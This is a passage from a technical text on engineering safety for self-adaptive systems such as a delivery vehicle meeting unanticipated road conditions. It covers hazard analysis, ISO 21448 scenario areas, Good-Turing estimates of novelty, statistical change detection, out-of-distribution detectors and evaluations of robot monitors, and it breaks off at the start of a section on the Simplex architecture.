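The delivery vehicle's adaptation is Type II because each way of braking is safe only on a suitable surface. It would be unsafe for the planner to select the snow mode on a road more slippery than snow. This could happen because a monitor is late, a sensor is faulty, or the store of models has no entry for such a road. The analysts can write that last scenario without thinking of ice. Oil and wet leaves can lead to the same unsafe command, and a single requirement, such as slowing down whenever measured friction is below 0.15, would address them all.

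Diemert and Weber tried the method on three systems. They found 1 hazard, 8 unsafe commands and 12 scenarios for a water heater, and 2 hazards, 29 unsafe commands and 33 scenarios for DeltaIoT, a radio network similar to the one described earlier. For an underwater vehicle called UNDERSEA, they found 3, 45 and 60. In one UNDERSEA scenario, a sensor slows down and the managing system correctly registers the change. But its stored model of how accuracy depends on speed is wrong, so it picks too high a speed and the vehicle records bad data. One of the DeltaIoT hazards is an inaccurate report to security staff. This hazard would cover the node that somebody moved to another room, but the network's goals for packet loss and battery life did not.

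These trials show that analysts can carry out the method, but not how much it misses. Diemert and Weber did the analyses themselves from published descriptions, and wrote only one or two scenarios per unsafe command because the number of possible scenarios grows combinatorially. They did not compare their results with those of ordinary STPA or check whether other analysts would get the same results.

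### The four scenario areas of ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a system misjudges its surroundings. It divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the designers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The delivery vehicle could meet all four:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
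|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a wet road, with braking to suit | Area 2: a snowy hill too steep for the vehicle to stop on |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a road covered in confetti that has no effect on grip | Area 3: wet ice |

According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the standard is original in explicitly addressing area 3. The wet-ice problem moves to area 2 once somebody discovers it, and to area 1 after the designers have added a safe response. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the activities behind these moves. Engineers identify hazards, look for design weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, modify the design, and then evaluate known and unknown scenarios separately. The search for hazards explicitly extends beyond the ODD, which matters for the vehicle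 because its written friction range excludes wet ice.

Engineers can test a known scenario directly. For unknown ones, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests, and *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) describes the required proof as statistical. Vehicles can be released while Area 3 still contains scenarios, as long as the residual risk from them meets a criterion the engineers set beforehand and the engineers keep monitoring the vehicles in use.

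### Combinations of listed values

Even a complete set of attributes produces more conditions than anyone can test. Twelve attributes with four values each give 4¹² (about 16.8 million) combinations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take 32 years. Some combinations are impossible, such as snow on a hot day, but removing them rarely leaves few enough to test.

A common compromise is pairwise coverage, in which every value of each attribute appears with every value of every other attribute in at least one test. Twelve attributes with four values each form 66 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 1,056. Because each test covers 66 of these combinations, 28 well-chosen tests can cover them all.

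The smaller test set can miss interactions among three or more attributes. There are 14,080 combinations of three values, and 28 tests can contain at most 6,160 of them, or 44%. Wet ice may well be among those left out. Suppose it forms when rain falls on frozen, unsalted ground. One test might have rain on frozen ground with salt, another rain on warm ground without salt, and a third frozen, unsalted ground in dry weather. Together these tests cover all three pairs, but none of them produces wet ice.

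Covering every combination of three values would catch this case, but it would need more tests and would still miss some interactions among four values. Hazard analysis can help the designers choose which larger combinations to test. No level of coverage helps with an attribute missing from the table, because no test sets its value.

### Estimating how often new conditions will appear

*SCOUT* (2025), a work on automated driving, defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. Nobody can turn this into a percentage by counting, because the total is unknown. But an estimate published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, and now called the Good-Turing estimate, avoids the need for a total:

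chance that the next trip brings a new kind of condition ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of trips).

If the delivery company has recorded 10,000 trips and 40 kinds of condition occurred exactly once each, the estimated chance that the next trip will bring a kind not in the records is 40/10,000, or one in 250.

This works because each recorded trip can be treated as if it were the next one and compared with the other 9,999. Its kind of condition is missing from the others only if that kind occurred once, so 40 of the 10,000 trips would have counted as new. The next trip should be new about as often. If another 20 kinds occurred twice each, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimate a standard error of √(40 + 2 × 20)/10,000, or 0.09 percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 0.2% and 0.6%.

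*Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) calls the estimated quantity the missing mass and the remaining 99.6% the sample coverage. Sample coverage is a share of trips, not of kinds. A missing mass of 0.4% could consist of 4,000 kinds that each occur once in a million trips, and the list might then contain only a small minority of all kinds.

For a given total risk, the more kinds of hazardous condition the list misses, the longer it takes to find them by further driving. Suppose unknown hazardous conditions affect one trip in 1,000. If there are 10 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 trips, a fleet will almost certainly meet all of them within 100,000 trips. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 10 million trips, the same fleet will meet about 1% of them, and fixing those will reduce the risk by about 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*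 (2020) warns that when many rare events make up much of the risk (a heavy-tailed distribution), finding enough of them before release may be too expensive to be feasible.

An operating condition that has occurred once or twice is on the list, but engineers may know little about how the system behaves in it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore estimates the total probability of all conditions with fewer than a chosen number of examples, including those missing from the list. In both wristband data on human activity and a set of 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four digits of the diagnosis code, about 95% of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five examples.

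Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence of a general property of deployed machine learning. The evidence is weak, because sorting a small sample into many fine categories will leave most of them nearly empty in almost any field. They also calculated the probabilities from observed frequencies, which assigns zero probability to any condition that was never observed. The 95% therefore describes conditions with little data and excludes the entirely new ones that the Good-Turing estimate is meant to account for.

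### What zero accidents can show

The Good-Turing estimate measures how often something new will happen, but not whether it will do harm. If the fleet has had no accidents, a different calculation gives an upper limit on the accident rate. Let p be the chance of an accident on any one trip. The chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

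because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 trips without an accident, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. It cannot say that the rate is zero.

Engineers can also use the rule in reverse to plan a test. Betschinske and colleagues show that the ISO 21448 example for automatic emergency braking does this with distance instead of trips. The required distance is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. To show at the 95% level that the delivery vehicle has at most one accident per million trips, the company needs 3 million trips without an accident. A fleet of 100 vehicles, each making 20 trips a day, would take about four years. If an accident happens during those trips, the system fails the test, and the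 company can't make up for it by extending the driving. To allow one accident, the company has to plan the test that way from the start, and it needs about 4.7 million trips.

A good overall record is also weak evidence of safety in new conditions. The 40 kinds of conditions that occurred once account for 40 of the 10,000 trips. Even with no accidents in those 40 trips, the accident rate in such conditions could be as high as 7%, although the upper limit for all trips together is 0.03%.

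### Where the assumptions fail

Both calculations assume that trips are independent, that the world doesn't change, and that people agree on how to classify what they see, but none of these assumptions holds for real fleets.

Conditions come in clusters. When a water main bursts on a freezing night, every vehicle that passes meets the same ice. If each of the 40 rare kinds had affected three trips on the same day instead of one, no kind would have occurred exactly once, and the Good-Turing estimate would have fallen to zero, even though the number of rare kinds was the same. The public activity dataset in the study by Pal and colleagues has a similar problem. They cut the recordings into five-second windows that start every two and a half seconds, so a movement lasting several seconds appears in more than one window. Counting days or separate weather events instead of trips reduces the clustering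 but leaves a much smaller sample.

The rule of three is also less reliable when observations are clustered. Ten thousand trips over the same few streets in the same month contain much less information than 10,000 trips spread over a year and a whole city.

Estimates from past records assume that the world does not change. Records from May to September contain no ice, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the vehicle will encounter unexpected ice in January. The same problem arises if the company expands to another city or a new type of scooter appears on the roads. A self-adaptive system may itself change too. If it has learned new settings after 5,000 trips, the earlier trips are evidence about a controller that is no longer in use. The formula for the test distance also assumes a constant rate. Betschinske and colleagues add that engineers must justify their choice of test routes,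 since the result holds only if the driving sufficiently covers the relevant scenarios, including the unknown ones.

The Good-Turing estimate can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on how people sort the conditions. If the records allow only dry road, wet road and snow, somebody will enter a trip over ice as snow and the estimate will be close to zero. If the records include the temperature to a tenth of a degree and the time to the second, every trip is unique and the estimate is 100%. Pal and colleagues split 14 activities in the public activity data into 44 and then 78 finer states, by sensor tilt and movement intensity. The thinly covered share rose each time, although the data were the same.

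A sensible rule is to put two trips in the same category only if the same response is safe for both. This makes the estimate meaningful for safety, but it relies on the designers' understanding of what affects safety, which may be incomplete. The estimates are therefore most useful for factors that people already record. A company can check those estimates by making them from one season's records and counting the new categories that appear in the next.

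### Prediction or adaptation

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into the list. In May 2021, SEAMS, the symposium on self-adaptive systems, held a debate on the statement that "handling unanticipated changes is the ultimate challenge for self-adaptation". Ivana Dusparic and Nicolás Cardozo agreed. In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, they argue that designers cannot feasibly specify behaviour for every possible change in advance, and that systems should learn suitable behaviour as they run. Gregor Engels of Paderborn University took almost the opposite position at SEAMS, in a paper whose title begins "Predict the Future" and names preventing unanticipated changes as the ultimate challenge.

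Others questioned the statement itself. Garlan objected that it can't be judged without defining "unanticipated". Kephart (2021), in *Handling Unanticipated Change is the Penultimate Challenge for Self Adaptive Systems*, regarded such work as a prerequisite for the harder problem of finding out what goals people want a system to pursue. Martina Maggio, who wanted to characterise the uncertainty first, asked whether a self-driving car on a freeway should allow for people jumping in front of it, given that nobody is supposed to be there. Any designer can think of that condition, but it is hard to decide whether the car must handle it and who is responsible if it does not.

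A finite list can cover infinitely many conditions if its entries are ranges, so the strong argument against prediction, that no finite list can be complete, is wrong if taken literally. Five ranges of friction, for example, can include every road surface. However, the response for each range has to suit the worst case in it. At 10 metres per second, a vehicle needs 64 metres to stop on wet ice with a friction coefficient of 0.08, but 255 metres if the coefficient is 0.02. A single response for everything below 0.15 would have to be slow enough for the second surface, which would reduce performance on the first.

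The claim holds up better for the attributes themselves. No amount of data can prove that the table includes every factor that matters, at least for a machine that works among people and weather. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* concludes that engineers have to accept that they cannot predict a system's context at design time. *Architecting Self-Adaptive Critical Systems* points to accident reports, many of which show that the designers' list of threats was incomplete. But accident reports are a biased sample because they leave out the conditions that designers foresaw and dealt with, so they don't show that making better lists is a poor use of effort.

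Relying on adaptation instead of a list of operating conditions still requires foresight, because someone has to choose the system's sensors and decide what it may safely try. Dusparic and Cardozo acknowledge that a system may lack the sensors to observe an unknown situation, and that learning new behaviour from scratch while running could harm performance.

### What the 2020 survey measured

In a survey of 51 specialists, 71% thought that self-adaptive systems can cope with some unanticipated change, a result that supporters of adaptation can cite. *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues, 2020) first reported the figure, and *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* used the same survey a year later. The survey team handed out questionnaires at the field's main conferences in 2019 and at a seminar in Japan in January 2020, and invited more experts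 by email, 14 of whom replied. The respondents ranged from PhD students to full professors. As researchers in the field, they had some reason to be optimistic about self-adaptive systems.

Respondents agreed or disagreed with the statement that "self-adapting systems cannot deal with unanticipated changes", which came with a sentence saying that they can deal only with anticipated ones. Someone who thinks such systems can handle even one kind of unanticipated change could disagree, as 71% did. The report's summary, that systems "can be engineered to cope with unanticipated change", sounds considerably stronger.

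The comments show that respondents understood the question in different ways. Seven of those who disagreed did so on principle, and one of them added that the field had not yet fully reached this goal. Asked how a system might react, nine respondents suggested adapting existing actions, four suggested creating new ones, and three suggested a default action such as switching off. If a default action counts as dealing with a change, even the sceptics might accept the claim, because a vehicle that cannot interpret its situation can stop without identifying the cause. Disagreement with the statement also varied by community, from 86% of respondents from the SASO conference series to 60% of the others.

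The same questionnaire asked about safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars. Of the 51 respondents, 44 (86%) chose providing assurances, meaning evidence that adaptation decisions are correct with respect to the goals, as an open challenge. Many of those who believed that systems could cope with unanticipated change must therefore also have thought that providing such evidence for safety-critical systems was still an unsolved problem.

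Designers can combine listing conditions with making the system respond safely to unfamiliar ones. Listing is most effective for conditions that are fairly common or that follow from a hazard designers can name, and the Good-Turing estimate can help them decide when to shift their effort. If another 10,000 trips reduce the estimated share of new conditions from 0.4% to 0.1%, the search is worth continuing. If the share falls only to 0.35%, most of the missing conditions are individually rare, so more driving will find them slowly. The money is then probably better spent on making the vehicle detect unfamiliar conditions and respond safely.

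## Detecting at run time that conditions are new

Novelty detection means deciding at run time that present conditions differ from those the design or training covered. The delivery vehicle only needs to detect that its friction readings fit none of the three listed modes; it does not need to recognise ice. Bayes' rule alone cannot reveal this mismatch, because it divides all the probability among those three modes. The five main kinds of test for novelty all trade false alarms against detection delay, the time between the change in conditions and the alarm.

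### Checking the listed attributes

The simplest monitor compares measured attributes with the limits in the written ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, note that most such monitors consist of explicit rules and that engineers can verify and certify them. People can also see the reason for an alarm, because they know which limit the system crossed.

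For the vehicle, the rule might be to raise an alarm whenever friction is below 0.15. Applied to single readings, this rule would be useless on snow. The sensor's standard deviation is 0.05, so about 2.3% of readings on snow fall below 0.15, which at ten readings a second means a false alarm every four or five seconds. If the vehicle averages its readings over one second, the standard deviation of the average is 0.016. The friction of snow is then more than six standard deviations above the limit and that of wet ice more than four below it, so errors almost disappear. Averaging delays the alarm by up to one second, or 10 metres of travel.

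A rule for detecting new conditions depends on accurate measurements of those conditions. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) presents a safety argument for an automated truck that leaves its ODD. It separates the claim that the truck classifies the conditions correctly from the claim that it compares them correctly with the permitted ones. A truck that mistakes heavy snowfall for light snowfall fails the first claim, even if its comparison is correct. Some attributes are not measured at all. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD that required clear daylight without fog or rain for a system that finds runways in aircraft camera images. Their monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude, because the images came without weather data.

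### Testing residuals against every listed model

A bank of models selects the mode with the smallest residual. A residual test instead checks whether even that residual is too large. For each mode, the monitor divides every residual by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the last N squares. For the true mode, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of N.

Over five readings on wet ice, the sum for the snow mode averages about 63. On real snow, five readings give a sum above 21 only about once in a thousand tries. The other two modes fit even worse, so the vehicle can reject all three within half a second. The method's main advantage is that the vehicle can do this without a description of ice.

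*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) builds this test into the Bayesian calculation. Any listed fault that fails the chi-squared test gets a likelihood of zero, and when all of them fail, the true fault is presumably not on the list. The algorithm resets the listed faults to equal probabilities before it declares an unlisted fault, because a burst of noise can make the right one fail the test. At the usual 5% significance level, a vehicle that ran ten tests a second would reject the true mode every two seconds on average.

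Designers can lower the significance level or wait for repeated failures. In *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a robot becomes "suspect" after a set number of consecutive failed tests and "faulty" only after a larger number. The monitor also stops declaring new faults while its estimate of the robot's state is too uncertain.

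The test depends on an accurate estimate of the sensor noise. If the designers had assumed a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the sum for snow from the five readings on ice would average only about 16, and the vehicle would usually accept snow as the true mode.

### Adding up small deviations

A small lasting shift can be invisible in any single reading and obvious in a hundred. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced, collects this evidence. It compares two distributions of readings, f₀ for normal conditions and f₁ for changed ones. For each reading x the monitor computes the log-likelihood ratio

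ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)),

which is positive if the reading fits the changed conditions better. It then updates a running sum W, which starts at zero:

new W = max(0, old W + ℓ(x)).

Under normal conditions ℓ is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After a change ℓ is positive on average, so W rises, and the monitor raises the alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Without the reset at zero, W could fall far below zero during a long normal period and would have to climb back before it could signal a change.

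*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the standard result for the threshold. With b = ln γ, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ samples. In a survey of the field, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the matching rule for the delay:

average delay ≈ ln γ / D.

D, the average of ℓ after the change, is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how much information each sample carries, on average, about the change. The rule is asymptotic, becoming accurate as false alarms become rare. In that limit, no other test with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter delay. For Gaussian noise whose mean shifts by d standard deviations, D = d²/2.

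Suppose the company accepts one false alarm per 10 hours. At 10 samples a second, that is one per 360,000 samples, and ln 360,000 is 12.8. The table compares the cumulative sum with a simple limit on single readings that has the same false alarm rate.

| Change while driving on snow | Information per sample | Delay with cumulative sum | Delay with limit on single readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction falls by one standard deviation, to 0.20 | 0.5 | about 26 samples (26 m) | about 5,000 samples (5 km) |
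| Snow gives way to wet ice, 3.4 standard deviations | 5.8 | two or three samples (2 to 3 m) | about 8 samples (8 m) |

For ice, the formula gives a delay of 2.2 samples, which is only a rough guide for a delay this short. Each reading adds 5.8 on average, so the sum typically reaches 11.6 after two readings and passes the threshold on the third.

These figures overstate how well the test handles unanticipated conditions, because designers need f₁, the distribution after the change, and would have to guess the size of the shift. If they tune the sum to one standard deviation, ice still triggers the alarm after about five readings. If they tune it to 3.4 and friction falls by only one standard deviation, each reading lowers the sum by 2.4 on average and the alarm may not come for a very long time. Tuning the test to the smallest shift that matters is therefore safer, as is running a second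 sum for shifts in the other direction. Xie and colleagues also describe a version that tries every possible shift and keeps the one that best fits the data. It usually can't use the simple running update, so engineers restrict it to a window of recent samples.

### When readings depend on one another

The calculation assumes that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. Sensors often break this assumption, for example because a filter smooths their output. Suppose the noise in the friction sensor changes only once a second, so that ten readings contain no more information than one. The sum tuned to one standard deviation then counts every random deviation ten times. A deviation of 1.8 standard deviations is enough to trigger a false alarm, and one that large occurs about every 27 seconds, whereas the company expected a false alarm every 10 hours.

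Designers can use fewer readings, or replace f₀ and f₁ with the probability of each reading given the ones before it. Xie and colleagues report that the delay rule then still holds under certain conditions, but designers have to model how the readings depend on each other. They can also test the residuals of a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts each measurement from a model and the earlier measurements. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) explains that these residuals are uncorrelated, while other common methods typically produce correlated residuals, which are difficult to test statistically. This advantage depends on the filter's model being right for normal conditions.

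### Why most alarms can be false

Even a test that works exactly as designed can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that the vehicle meets a new condition once in 1,000 hours and always detects it, but also raises a false alarm once every 10 hours. Over 1,000 hours, it raises 100 false alarms and one real one, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. This base-rate problem arises because new conditions are rare, and a more sensitive detector does not solve it.

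In theory, a higher threshold makes false alarms rarer with little added delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 hours, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 26 samples to 35, the delay for ice rises by less than one sample, and half of all alarms would be real. But this holds only if the noise follows the assumed distribution far into its tails. A metal plate in the road or a loose connector can produce readings that no reasonable threshold excludes, and designers usually learn how often that happens only from long periods of normal operation.

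The percentage of alarms that are real matters less when the response is mild. A vehicle that slows for a few seconds every 10 hours loses little, but one that stops in traffic and calls for help creates a new risk.

### Conformal tests

Conformal tests avoid the need for a noise curve. The monitor gives each new reading a score for strangeness, such as its distance from the expected value, and ranks it among n scores from normal operation. The result is a p-value:

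p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as strange) / (n + 1).

If conditions have not changed and the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, small p-values are no more common than large ones. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how to turn this into an alarm by imagining a bettor who bets that conditions have changed. One possible bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1/(2√p) at every reading. Under normal conditions this factor averages one, and the chance that the money ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%, the monitor waits until the money has grown a hundredfold. With 999 reference scores, a reading stranger than all of them has p = 0.001 and multiplies the money by 15.8. Two such readings in a row multiply it by 250 and set off the alarm.

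The bettor needs more evidence if the change comes late. With this bet, ten seconds of ordinary driving typically reduce the money to about four billionths of the starting sum, so an alarm then takes nine very strange readings instead of two. Restarting the bet from time to time fixes this, but replaces the lifetime guarantee with an average time between false alarms. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) addresses late changes and a related flaw in standard versions, which add each new score to the reference set. After a change, the strange scores gradually become part of what counts as normal, and the evidence weakens. The paper's method instead compares every score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the error in that set.

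Exchangeability is hard to satisfy for a moving machine. *WATCH* (2025) describes the standard conformal bet as a continual test of this assumption, so an ordinary drive from city streets to a country road could trigger an alarm. In *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring*, Kotla (2026) tried to predict loss of grip by applying a simpler conformal method to data from 19 Formula One drivers in one race. The method flagged 15.3% of all samples but predicted none of the 14 recorded incidents. Successive residuals were strongly correlated for every driver, which Kotla considers a plausible cause of the false alarms.

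The result is weak evidence about conformal tests in general. In all 14 incidents, a car crossed the track limits, which can happen without any loss of grip. Kotla also used the same data to fit the model of normal behaviour and to set the alarm threshold. A model's errors are smaller on the data it was fitted to, so the threshold was probably too low from the start.

### Detectors for learned perception

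These tests cannot work directly on a camera image because it contains too many numbers. The neural network that interprets the image may also give a wrong output with high confidence when the input is unlike its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are designed to recognise such inputs. Some measure properties of the image or its distance from the training examples, and others check for unusual activity inside the network or low confidence in its output.

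Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are useful because, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, a trained model does not adequately cover its whole written operational design domain (ODD), and no rule about weather or road type will find the gaps. However, an OOD detector that is itself a neural network needs its own training and safety evidence. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes such detectors for this reason and adds that each would require another ODD.

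Dario and colleagues tested three monitors in sequence on their runway finder. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. The second checked whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges were within the range of the training data. The third looked for unusual values in the network's final layer. The network made errors on 20% of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training set. Together, the monitors caught about half of these errors. They also rejected 31% of all images even though the network had handled those images correctly, so about three out of four rejections were false alarms. The monitors were deliberately simple and the standard for a correct answer was strict, but Dario and colleagues consider this level of availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

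Robots controlled by a learned policy, a network that turns camera images into movements, pose a similar problem. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) used five out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to predict when such a policy would fail. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5. The five scores had balanced accuracies between 0.54 and 0.64 on tasks they had been set up for, and between 0.55 and 0.70 on other tasks.

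### What a detector can learn without examples of novelty

Some of this difficulty is fundamental. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether an algorithm trained only on ordinary data can be guaranteed to detect new data. They call the problem learnable if, as the training data grow, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers could achieve. This must hold for every pairing of ordinary and new data in a stated set.

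The first obstacle to detecting new conditions is that their readings can overlap with those from familiar ones. A friction reading of 0.17 is 1.6 standard deviations from snow and 1.8 from wet ice, so it could easily come from either. The best threshold between them depends on how common ice is, which cannot be learned from data collected on snow. Fang and colleagues proved that this kind of overlap makes detection unlearnable when the family of available classifiers includes ones that would be perfect on the ordinary data alone and on the new data alone. Therefore, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can succeed against every possible kind of novelty.

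Even when ordinary and new inputs do not overlap, detection is unlearnable for families of models of limited complexity that can flag any single input as new and can also accept an unlimited number of inputs as ordinary. For standard fully connected networks without overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

The paper also shows that detection is learnable in some practical settings, for instance when new images clearly differ from the ordinary ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that designers need different algorithms for different situations and should not expect a universal one. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), keeps both the impossibility theorems and the observation that their conditions may fail in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution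 (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) find the earlier theory too pessimistic for a method that works reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data must suffice for all cases, from non-uniform learnability, in which the amount may vary. Several negative results become positive under the second definition.

The theorems rule out a guarantee of detecting every new condition, but most designers ask for much less. The vehicle's single readings on snow and ice overlap, but one-second averages hardly do. Some overlap always remains, though the errors it causes become too rare to matter. The theorems do imply that a detector's good performance on the unfamiliar conditions in its test is no guarantee that it will recognise any other unfamiliar condition.

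### Error rates on robots and vehicles

Tests on physical machines have had mixed results. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues, 2025) used a simple residual test on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor compares the commanded speed and turn rate with the measured ones, and reports a slip when the difference is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. It needs no tyre model. It reported slips with an average delay of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, depending on the surface.

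That method works only when the tyres are slipping, and a cruising car's tyres barely slip. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) therefore uses a neural network trained to distinguish snow and ice from dry or damp road during gentle driving. The network takes in two seconds of wheel speeds, torques and accelerations at a time. Its output is smoothed over 30 successive results, which gives an expected delay of about three seconds, or 30 metres of travel for the delivery vehicle.

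In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitored a humanoid robot. They trained a network on simulated normal movement and set its alarm thresholds from three minutes of normal operation on the real robot. They then staged pushes, collisions, extra loads, motor failures and other disturbances. In simulation, checking each sensor channel separately proved important, because most anomalies appear in only a few channels and averaging over all of them hides the signs.

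Two other monitors check whether a robot is failing at its task rather than whether conditions are new. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes one for a robot that packs reels. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) tests Sentinel, which combines a check for erratic movement with a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress. The test included closing boxes of unfamiliar sizes.

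| Source | What the monitor had to detect | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oeltjen and colleagues | Slips of a model car in 56 runs | 148 of 148 | 2 |
| Hariharan and colleagues | Snow or ice, in two-second windows | 89% of windows | 1.2% of windows on dry or damp road |
| Munn and colleagues | Staged disturbances of a humanoid | 56 of 63 runs | 1 in 15 normal runs |
| *RoboMonitor* | Failures in 40 packing trials | 15 of 18 | None |
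| *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | Failures in closing boxes | 100% | 13% |

The perfect score for the model car comes from three indoor surfaces, all with far more grip than ice. Hariharan and colleagues cut overlapping windows from the same drives and divided them between training and testing, so their figures may be too good. They judged performance on entirely new drives only by eye. Their network also chooses between two predefined classes, which exclude wet roads and slush. Sentinel's check for erratic movement found 99% of erratic failures by itself. Adding the second detector raised detection to 100%, but that detector adds its own false alarms.

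The humanoid monitor did much better than three older methods, which detected between 26% and 29% of the disturbed runs in the same recordings. But it raised one false alarm in the 15 normal runs, which lasted between 1 and 10 minutes each, or at most two and a half hours in total. That suggests a rate of at least 0.4 false alarms per hour. If real anomalies occurred once in 1,000 hours, about 0.2% of alarms would be real. In the test, 56 of the 57 alarms were real because four-fifths of the runs contained a disturbance. The estimate is crude, since it rests on a single false alarm in a deliberately difficult run, but none of these tests ran long enough to measure a rate as low as one false alarm in 10 hours.

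Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *EgoOddball*. In many tests a robot's run stops when the task succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed time will pick out mostly failures. Li and colleagues put such a clock, with no sensors, through the evaluation of FIPER, a published monitor. On four of five tasks the clock equalled or beat FIPER's balanced accuracy, and on one it scored 0.97 against 0.71. In 816 new runs with another robot policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's score from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.97.

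Some monitors may use this shortcut. In the Sentinel tests, one version of the vision-language model raised false alarms on the grounds that the time was up and the task was unfinished. When the score also rewarded early alarms, the clock did not significantly outperform FIPER on any task, so designers can reduce the problem by using such a score. They can also compare only runs still in progress after the same elapsed time. After a quarter of the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data. In the humanoid test, the bias would, if anything, run the other way, because many disturbed runs ended early for safety.

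### What novelty detection misses

Some new conditions leave no trace in the monitored signals, as when somebody moves a radio node to another room. Ice leaves almost none while a car is cruising. The delivery vehicle example assumes a friction sensor, but production cars cannot measure friction directly and must infer it from how the tyres behave. Kong and colleagues describe the general problem. If two models differ only in how the machine responds to a certain command, and the controller never gives that command, no amount of data can tell them apart. Their remedy is to choose commands that reveal the difference, such as a light tap on the brakes. This helps only when a safe command can reveal it.

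Other conditions are new but harmless. When Dario and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to their images, the network still handled 71% of them correctly, but the monitor of image properties rejected nearly all. A designer who wants fewer such alarms has to define what counts as harmless and then test for it. *PATCH* (2026) does this for robot arms, where the monitor should respond only to an obstruction that stays. It counts false alarms separately for undisturbed runs, irrelevant changes in the scene and obstructions that soon move away.

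Danger can also arise in familiar conditions. The vehicle may correctly identify ordinary snow and still be going too fast for the hill ahead. In the runway test, half of the network's errors passed all three monitors, and many of the images involved presumably looked much like the training data. A novelty detector therefore cannot replace a direct check of the safety requirement, such as comparing the stopping distance with the free distance ahead.

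Finally, a pattern can be abnormal across a fleet although every event in it is normal. Suppose that each of 100 delivery vehicles makes one unplanned stop in a ten-hour day. If 12 of them stop within the same ten minutes, something has probably affected them all, such as low sun shining into their cameras. If the stops were independent, this would happen in only about one in five million ten-minute periods. No vehicle can detect the pattern from its own data, however good its monitor is, so the company has to combine the stop records from all the vehicles and test the total.

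## Choosing a fallback that is still safe in an unknown condition

In most designs, an alarm makes the system give control to a fallback controller that is simpler than the main one and that engineers have checked separately. The delivery vehicle's fallback might be to brake to a stop. Engineers can often prove that such a fallback is safe, but the proof relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings. An unanticipated condition can make that model wrong just when the vehicle needs the fallback.

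### The Simplex architecture

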